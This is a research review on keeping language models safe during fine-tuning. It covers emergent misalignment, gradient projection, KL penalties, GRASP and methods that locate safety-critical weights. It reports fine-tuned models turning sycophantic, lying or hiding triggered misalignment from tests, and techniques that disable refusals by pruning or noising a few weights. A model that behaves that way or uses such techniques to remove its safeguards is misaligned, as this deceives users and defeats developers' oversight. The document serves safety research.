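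In the four-weight example, with target gradient (2, 1, -1, 3) and protected gradient (1, -1, -1, -1), k is ¼. Suppose a second safety loss, which the reference data miss, has gradient (1, 0, -1, -2). Its cosine with the protected gradient is 4/(√6 × √4), or about 0.82, so the two gradients point in similar directions. The plain step raises this second loss at a rate of 3 per unit of learning rate. The projected step keeps the measured loss the same but still raises the second loss at a rate of 2.

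### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained only code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

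Ordinary safety data can hide misalignment from standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat examples. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

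A second test used recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test gradient methods, but a check against ordinary chat questions would probably have found little wrong with these models.

Fine-tuned models tend to give more harmful answers to prompts that are closer to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts were from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was -0.73.

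### Two experiments with limited alignment data

In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal and colleagues tested whether a small set of alignment data can prevent such side effects. The set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and left out many of the contexts where the unwanted behaviour could appear.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The goal was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions but behaved well elsewhere, an artificial test of whether a method can confine a change to one domain. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

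The second trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at these problems and at related arithmetic, but it also became sycophantic, confirming wrong claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it could give the correct answer. Here the alignment data showed the assistant correcting users only about capital cities.

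Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods:

- **Mixing** adds the alignment data to the training data, sometimes with extra weight.
- **A KL penalty** penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the alignment data.
- **A representation constraint** penalises changes in its internal activations on those data.
- **Gradient projection** removes the task gradient's component along the alignment gradient.
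- **Safe LoRA** projects the LoRA update onto a subspace derived from the difference between the base model's weights and the aligned model's.
- **DPO** adds preference training on the alignment data.
- **O-LoRA**, from continual learning, treats the two datasets as separate tasks.

They varied the strength of most methods and plotted task performance against alignment. In the medical experiment, mixing reduced general alignment slightly. Giving the alignment data more weight improved alignment but made the model learn the task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best balance between the two, but neither removed the trade-off.

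In the sycophancy experiment, by contrast, gradient projection had the best position on the plot, though the KL penalty and the representation constraint also did well. This result doesn't support the post's headline claim that a simple KL penalty beats more sophisticated methods. But projection's lead is uncertain, because the error bars were wide even with six training runs.

### Why might a penalty on outputs generalise better?

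Azarbal and colleagues projected the task gradient at every step, whether or not the gradients conflicted, and then passed it to the optimiser. Like OGD, their method therefore discarded changes that would have helped. It had no obvious setting to vary, so it appears on the plot as a single point, while the KL penalty has a curve. If the optimiser was Adam, its scaling could have partly undone the projection.

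A KL penalty has at least two advantages over this version. First, it corrects drift. Once the outputs have moved, its gradient pulls them back, whereas projection alone only tries to stop the next step from making the average alignment loss worse. In the four-weight example, adding the protected gradient to the projected step changes progress on the unmeasured safety loss from -2 to 2. (SafeGrad does add it, and uses a KL loss too.)

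Second, the penalty is zero only if the outputs match the original model's at every position in every alignment example. Projection against one average gradient, by contrast, lets some examples get worse as others improve. Matching many separate outputs restricts weight changes in many more directions, and some of those directions may also affect behaviour outside the alignment set.

The comparison between the KL penalty and mixing is confounded, however. The original model hadn't written the answers in the medical experiment's alignment set, and some weren't especially well aligned. Mixing trained the model to imitate those answers, while the KL penalty used the same data to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

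A KL penalty can also look good because it limits every kind of generalisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Inoculation Adapters*, using nine tests in which the model had to generalise one trait, such as answering in French, without generalising another, such as broad misalignment. Overall, the KL penalty performed worst of the four existing methods, even with its strength chosen separately for each test. However, the confidence intervals were wide.

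The penalty's effect depends heavily on the data it is applied to. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) applied it to the fine-tuning data itself. On a dataset of bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%. But on an algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, accuracy was at most 1%, compared with 30% to 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty opposed the change that the task required. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

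### Removing a concept during training

Another approach is to identify the unwanted behaviour inside the model and stop training from using it. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, it projects those directions out of the activations, which also prevents gradients from flowing along those directions.

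*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold on two models, but the method needs people to interpret the directions found in each model. A direction found in one case may not work in another. When Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

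Casademunt and colleagues later tested whether CAFT works by changing the activations or the gradients. For one model, removing the concept from the activations alone worked almost as well as full CAFT. For the other, this didn't reduce misalignment at all, but removing the concept from the gradient alone recovered most of CAFT's effect. Changing only the gradient can therefore be enough, but they couldn't explain why the two models differed.

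### GRASP

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers go further and use no labels or safety examples to find the unwanted direction. Their method, GRASP, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
2. Apply SVD to the change in each weight matrix, and keep the strongest output direction u and input direction v.
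3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model.
4. At every step, subtract from each matrix's gradient its component along uvᵀ.

The reasoning is that an unwanted trait, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many different ways. Let s be the average strength of the trait's gradient, m the length of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough data, the match between the strongest direction and the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

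1 - 2m/(s√r)

If the trait's gradient is twice as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8. If they are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound falls to 0, which guarantees no match. The algorithm would still remove the strongest direction, even if that direction represented the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction first, so the method still requires some human judgement.

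The first test of GRASP used a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. The task score, which is the share of code completions with a vulnerability, was 39.9% before fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 epochs | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
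| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the misalignment that the test detected. It achieved 86% of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in task score after two epochs and 97% after three. In the version with a labelled direction, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch, which shows how a fixed projection can fail. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the return to the model learning other directions for the same persona.

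The second test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% and matched ordinary fine-tuning on the medical task. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions produced 1.3% misaligned answers but scored higher on the medical task.

The third test measured a subtler change, in political leaning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained the same small model on 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then asked it about subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), its average score rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP prevented more than half of the drift.

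They also report that the model gave better financial advice with GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning. Advice quality, scored from 0 to 5, was 1.69 before training, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. Both methods made the model worse at its intended task, so the test can't show that GRASP preserves useful learning.

AdamW did little to undo the projection. In the medical test, the share of each matrix's change along the removed direction averaged 0.72 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP. The weights therefore barely moved in that direction, but the same behaviour could still return through another one.

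### When must a local change spread?

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give conditions under which fine-tuning on one set of examples must change predictions on another. They measure this spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs, so it counts helpful and harmful changes alike.

A linear layer shows the mechanism. In the earlier three-weight example, the new input is (1, 0, 1), and its output has to change by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along that input until the output is right, which gives a change of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The output for any other input changes by its dot product with this vector, so the output for the old input (1, 1, 0) changes by 0.5.

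For a nonlinear network, the gradients of the outputs take the place of the inputs. The gradients on the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions, called the tangent space, and training with small changes stays close to it. The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much a move of length 1 within this space changes the outputs on the other distribution, taking the direction that changes them least. If γ is above zero, every direction available to training affects the other distribution. The theorem then gives

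spillover ≥ C(γ‖e‖/σ)²

where e is the list of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the largest amount by which a unit move can change the outputs on those examples, and C is a constant. Here the scale of the model's outputs is set to 1.

Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't prevent spillover, because the weights must move by some minimum amount to fit the new examples. In experiments on a small attention model, penalizing weight changes reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

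The proof assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent, few examples and small weight changes. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because a single direction with little effect on the other distribution can make γ small. Awasthi and colleagues tested only small models, so the theorem is a possible but unconfirmed explanation of emergent misalignment in language models.

The theorem covers unprotected training, and projection can avoid spillover on the reference data by leaving the original tangent space. In the linear example, protecting the old input (1, 1, 0) changes the weight update to (⅓, -⅓, ⅔). The output for the new input is still right, and the output for the old input doesn't change. But the protection increases the spillover on a third input, (0, 0, 1), whose output now changes by ⅔ instead of ½.

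### What a reference set would have to cover

Suppose a check rejects any step that raises the loss on any reference example, to first order. By Farkas' lemma, the check also covers another loss, meaning that no step that passes raises it to first order, if and only if that loss's gradient is a sum of the reference gradients with non-negative weights. In the four-weight example, the protected gradient alone doesn't cover the second safety loss, whose gradient is (1, 0, -1, -2). Adding a reference example with gradient (0, 1, 0, -1) would cover it, because the two reference gradients add up to that vector.

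A few hundred examples can't meet this condition for every behaviour of a model with billions of weights, so a developer has to choose which behaviours are most important to cover. The evidence suggests prioritising prompts close to the fine-tuning data. In the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy task where a model assigned colours according to trigger words. After training changed the rule for words such as "happy", the model got every other category wrong. Words for negative emotions, the closest category, were the hardest to protect.

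Closeness depends on format as well as subject. A model trained on insecure code would need reference prompts that ask ordinary questions in the style of a coding task. But these prompts are close to the ones where the model's behavior is supposed to change. As the swapped-operator task shows, protecting the training prompts themselves can stop the model from learning the task, so the developer has to decide where the intended change should end.

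The reference set should also cover more than refusals, since lying, sycophancy and political slant can all change in answers to harmless requests. To find useful examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the losses of an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones, and chose safe answers to which the misaligned models assigned much lower probability. They left out refusals because including them had made the trained model less coherent. In the medical test, mixing in 5% of this data reduced misaligned answers from 19.8% to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for randomly chosen data. The misaligned models had learned from other datasets, so a developer wouldn't need to know in advance exactly how the new data would cause harm.

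Another option is to measure gradients on the harmful behaviour itself. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) took harmful answers from models trained on insecure code and compared the answers' gradients with those of the training examples. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. These models were already misaligned, but a developer would need the signal before the model became misaligned.

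## Can gradient conflict locate safety-relevant behaviour?

A claim to have located safety inside a model can mean that safety training and general ability conflict in some part of the network, that removing a part breaks the model's refusals, or that training a part makes the model safer with little loss of its other abilities. These findings are easy to confuse, and the weights involved can be entirely different.

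Suppose a model has three weights, A, B and C, with progress defined as before.

| Weight | Value | Safety gradient | Capability gradient | Product of the gradients | Change in safety loss if set to zero | Safety progress from training it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | -2 | -4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | -0.3 | 9 |

Removing a weight, by setting it to zero, changes the safety loss, to first order, by minus the weight's value times its safety gradient. Gradient conflict doesn't depend on the weight's value. Only A has conflicting gradients, but its value is already zero, so removing it does nothing. Removing B does the most harm to safety. C is the best weight to train, and removing it would make the model slightly safer.

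### Four tests for a claim of location

Whichever meaning a researcher has in mind, the claim should pass four tests:

1. **It beats a random selection of equal size.** Training fewer weights usually does less damage, whichever weights they are. Random attention heads gave most of CAST's benefit, and a random mask matched SalUn's.
2. **Intervention confirms it.** Changing the place has to change the model's safety. A large gradient is only a prediction that it will.
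3. **It is stable across data and training.** A different sample of harmful requests, or a later checkpoint, should lead to much the same place.
4. **It is specific to safety.** A model also stops refusing if it can no longer understand the request.

### Sparse safety weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that Llama 2's refusals need and its other abilities don't. They scored each weight w by the average over examples of

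|w × gradient of the loss|

which estimates how much the loss on an example would change if the weight were zero. They computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. From the weights with the highest safety scores, they then discarded any that also had a high score on the ordinary instructions.

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Removing the top safety weights without the discarding step also disabled the model's refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. The discarding step therefore makes the selection much more specific to safety.

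The drop in general ability, from 58% to 50% accuracy, is larger than it sounds. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so the drop removes almost 40% of the margin above guessing. A version that removed directions instead of single weights did better. In one setting, it raised the attack success rate to 71% for plain requests and above 90% for two kinds of jailbreak, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

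Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so incoherent text would count too. They mainly compared their method with other ways of ranking weights. In a separate experiment, removing a random 10% of weights pushed accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened safety. Removing a random 3% would have been the right control.

The discarding step also makes the search less likely to find weights where the gradients conflict. A weight with a high safety score and a low score on ordinary instructions tends to have a small gradient on those instructions, so the product of its two gradients is small, whether positive or negative. Almost by construction, then, the two objectives hardly interact at the weights whose removal breaks refusals.

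Finding these weights didn't help protect them. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
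| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When fine-tuning used 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the weights that refusals depend on may not be the ones that later training changes to undo them.

### SET and SPA

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replace the weight's value in the score with a typical size of change:

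score = |σ × gradient of S|

S is the average probability that the model's answers to harmful requests are safe, as estimated by a separate judge model. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the method replaces each one with a smooth mixture of possible words. σ is a standard deviation computed from one copy of the model, presumably over the weights in the same matrix, since one copy has only one value for each weight.

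To confirm the scores, they added random noise to the top 1% of weights and measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Their judge counted only full compliance, so gibberish would not pass as a successful attack.

| Model | No noise | Noise on random 1% | Noise on top 1%, Wei and colleagues' score | Noise on top 1%, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
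| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

This clearly passes the first two tests, but the location of the top weights varies with the architecture. In ordinary models, many of them were in the value matrices of attention and the MLPs of the middle layers. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Qwen3-30B, they were in the MLPs of the late layers.

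Qi and colleagues then used the scores in two opposite ways. Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) trains only the top 1% of weights on safe answers, for models that have had no safety training. After 100 steps, attack success on HarmBench fell from 72.4% to 7.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.2% to 5.2% on Llama-3-8B. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 61.2% and 32.7%. (For Llama, the paper's text gives 9.1% and 35.0% in what seems to be the same experiment.)

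SET may outperform random weights partly because it learns faster. Under gradient descent, the first-order reduction in loss from training a set of weights is proportional to the sum of their squared gradients, so training weights with large safety gradients will teach refusals faster at first. A random set might have matched SET with more steps or a higher learning rate.

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) does the reverse, training only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on a customer's task. Across three models and three tasks (news classification, medical questions and school mathematics), attack success on HarmBench rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points with SPA and by 8.8 to 11.4 points when a random 10% of weights were trained instead. On a harder set of jailbreaks, it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points with SPA and by 15.3 to 17.8 points with the random selection. SPA also did slightly better on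 the task itself in all nine comparisons, making this one of the clearest improvements over a random control that I know of in this literature.

SPA's result is hard to reconcile with the failure of freezing on Llama 2. SPA trained 10% of the weights, while Wei and colleagues left at least a third free to change, and the models and scores also differed. The difference in training data may matter most, because training on general instructions works against refusals more directly than training on sorting news stories does.

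Both scores take absolute values, which discards the signs needed to detect gradient conflict. A weight could therefore have a high score even if its safety and capability gradients have the same sign.

### SafeEvo

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for refusal in models that had only been through pre-training. Such models already refuse some harmful requests. SafeEvo leaves the weights as they are and learns a mask that switches each MLP neuron on or off. Three terms in the loss shape the mask:

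- the neurons left on, called the refusal circuit, should refuse harmful requests by themselves;
- the remaining neurons should comply with those requests;
- the circuit should be small.

The attention layers stay intact in both cases. In all three models tested, the circuit contained less than 1% of the neurons. It refused every harmful request in a dataset not used in the search, whereas the full models refused 16% to 48%. Switching the circuit off raised attack success on HarmBench from 48% to 91% on Llama-3-8B, from 33% to 89% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 42% to 88% on Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

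These results don't quite establish that the circuit existed before the search. Llama-3-8B has about a million neurons by SafeEvo's count, and choosing which of them to switch off is itself a kind of training. The search may have created a refusing circuit by combining existing neurons, which would explain why the circuit refuses so much more often than the model it came from. Random neurons are also a weak control, because nobody optimised the selection for anything. A mask trained in the same way to produce an unrelated behaviour would be a better control.

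SafeEvo fails the stability test by its own measurements. Repeated searches on the same checkpoint found circuits with an average overlap of 26%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit. That is far above the 0.4% expected by chance, but it means two circuits of equal size would share only about 41% of their neurons. Yu and colleagues conclude that refusal circuits are not unique. The circuit also changed during safety training, until its overlap with the original fell to about 60%.

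They then confined safety training to one circuit, using LoRA additions that change only its neurons. The table compares this with LoRA on the whole model and LoRA on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Lower attack success and higher accuracy on school mathematics are better.

| Model and training | Attack success, whole model | Attack success, random | Attack success, circuit | Mathematics, random | Mathematics, circuit |
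|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 17.0% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama, preference | 17.0% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.6% | 20.8% | 6.9% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen, preference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Mistral, supervised | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.5% | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| Mistral, preference | 16.4% | 37.7% | 7.6% | 34.1% | 33.5% |

Training the circuit did better on safety than training random neurons in five of the six cases and tied in the other. A repeat with four training runs per model confirmed the advantage, which was 7 to 15 points. On mathematics, training random neurons did better in four of the six cases. So the location made the safety training more effective, but changing few weights seems to protect capability wherever those weights are.

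The safety gain was also narrower than the HarmBench results suggest. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that also checks for needless refusals, supervised training of Llama's circuit lowered attack success only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while training the whole model lowered it to 50.5%. With preference training on Qwen, attack success was 36.0% when only the circuit was trained and 1.0% when the whole model was trained.

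### Do helpful and harmful updates share directions?

Ponkshe et al. argue against the idea that safety-relevant behaviour can be located in a distinct part of a model's weight space. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, applied SVD to the difference, and treated the strongest directions as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The top directions carried more of the effect of fine-tuning than random directions did, but this was true for both mathematics and harmful answers, so the subspace was not specific to safety.

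They next trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data to see whether filtering could remove the harm and keep the mathematics gain. They conclude that it can't, because the two fall proportionally, but their figures don't show a consistent proportion. Keeping only the top half of the directions preserved 41% to 45% of the rise in harmfulness in three Qwen models, while it preserved 62% of the mathematics gain in the smallest model, 33% in the middle one and 14% in the largest. The largest model gained only seven points in total, so noise may explain some of this variation.

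To look for a safety subspace anywhere else, they compared whole updates. For each one, they took enough of its strongest output directions to cover a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are two such sets, with k₁ and k₂ perpendicular directions of length 1, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap measure projects unit vectors from the smaller subspace onto the larger one and averages their squared lengths after projection. It ranges from 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular to 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be high. In three dimensions, for example, a line at 45 degrees to a plane has an overlap of 0.5 with it, which is less than the average of 0.67 for a random line.

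Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the strongest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates, not the harmful and alignment updates. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have shared it, since they change safety in opposite ways. When a model trained only on safe answers replaced the aligned one, the strongest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

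This is good evidence against defences that filter out a fixed subspace, but it leaves several kinds of location open.

Like Young's tax rate, the measure ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. Gradients can conflict only if they share directions, so we should expect high overlap where conflict is strong.

It also covers only the output side of each weight matrix. Two updates that write to the same output direction in response to perpendicular inputs have an overlap of 1, although they can't conflict in that layer.

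We also can't conclude much about sparse weights from this result. A scattered 3% of the entries in a matrix needn't form a small subspace, so Wei and colleagues' result is compatible with this one. Refusals may depend on a few weights, while harmful fine-tuning bypasses them along directions that all learning uses. The freezing experiment also supports this possibility.

Ponkshe et al. repeated the comparison on the models' activations and again found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap. But the strongest directions are those in which activations vary most, and a direction that accounts for little of the variation could still separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

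### Does unlearning need the right location?

Unlearning offers a more direct check, because researchers can update different regions and compare which updates remove the knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments of this kind in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and found no strictly determined set of weights that must change for unlearning to work. This undermines the assumption that unlearning succeeds because a method finds the right region.

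Such tests are weak because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing which weights would store the facts. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. After unlearning, they tested how well a method's changes identified the weights that stored the forget set. Their measure is the probability that a random storage weight gets a higher score than a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance.

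One of the methods, MemFlex, resembles locating by conflict. It uses gradients to find modules where the forget and retain data diverge, and updates only those. On email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three methods scored above 0.515, even though Boglioni and colleagues scored each method's changes in whichever of several ways favoured it most. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915.

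The test puts MemFlex at a disadvantage because MemFlex selects which modules to update. The storage weights were scattered at random, so every large module held about the same share of them, and no choice of modules could have done much better than chance. SimNPO doesn't have this limitation because it can change any weight. After unlearning, it reproduced the true email addresses far less often than MemFlex did, yet its changes were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored.

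Knowing the location did help the forgetting last. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, the method given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, though SimNPO resisted equally well for phone and licence numbers. Location may matter more here than in Lee and colleagues' experiments because LACUNA forces each fact into a small set of weights, which ordinary training does not do.

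### CLUE and CURE

None of the safety methods above uses gradient conflict to find its region. Two unlearning methods start from conflict, but both look for it in circuits, which are the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and the connections between them.

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and expresses each as a logical formula. The formulas use AND gates, where a part is active only if all its inputs are, and OR gates, where one active input is enough. A solver then looks for a way to switch the forget circuit off while leaving the retain circuit on.

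Suppose the forget circuit works if either part A or part B is active, and the retain circuit needs B. Turning off the forget circuit means switching off both parts, which would also disable the retain circuit. CLUE therefore classes A as a forget neuron and B as a conflict neuron. (Its "neurons" can be whole MLPs or attention matrices.) It trains the forget neurons on the forget loss alone, then trains the conflict neurons on both losses. CLUE identifies conflict as a logical contradiction, without comparing gradients.

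CLUE's tasks include removing hazardous knowledge and toxic answers, and it reports better forgetting and retention than earlier localisation methods. Its main baselines are those methods and standard unlearning losses, so the comparison doesn't cover the first test, which uses an equal number of random parts. There is interventional evidence for the circuits, since the search works by disturbing and restoring activations. The evidence for stability and specificity is weaker, because each retain set is a single narrow task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. A "forget neuron" is therefore only a part that this task doesn't depend on, and the same part could become a conflict neuron if the retain set were a logic task.

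*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) aims to delete a user's history from language models that recommend products. It first shows that, early in training with an existing method, the update keeps switching between favouring the forget loss and favouring the retain loss. CURE then estimates each connection's importance from a first-order approximation of how the recommendation would change without it. It sorts modules into forget-specific, retain-specific and shared groups, and updates each group by a different rule.

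CURE's importance score is an absolute value, like the safety scores, so a shared module may be one where the two objectives agree. The paper reports improvements over the baseline of 18% in unlearning and 6% in usefulness, but it compares complete methods, so the gains could come from the different update rules as easily as from the choice of modules. Removing a sample of connections and measuring the effect would meet the second test better than the approximation does. The fourth test doesn't apply, because a purchase history has nothing to do with safety.

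### Behaviour other than refusal

The safety studies here all measure how a model answers harmful requests. Qi and colleagues name legal and financial safety as areas for later work. RepSelect reduced sycophantic answers, but without measuring gradient conflict. For deception, Wei and colleagues cite *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Guo and Ren, 2023), which studies models told to lie on true-or-false questions. It uses probes and patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to find where lying occurs in the model, but does not study gradient conflict.

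Refusal is unusually easy to locate because refusals are short and alike, so a few hundred examples give a consistent gradient. Deception is harder because deceptive answers have no typical wording. The same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another, depending on what each represents as true, and a loss on written examples can't tell these apart. Training on instructed lies avoids this problem, but it would locate the ability to lie on request, and a model's own tendency to deceive may come from somewhere else.

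Sycophancy is easier to study, because a researcher can keep the question fixed and change only the opinion the user expresses. This makes the fourth test quite precise. Changing the proposed region should make the model agree less often with users who are wrong, without making it agree less often with users who are right or changing its answers when the user gives no opinion.
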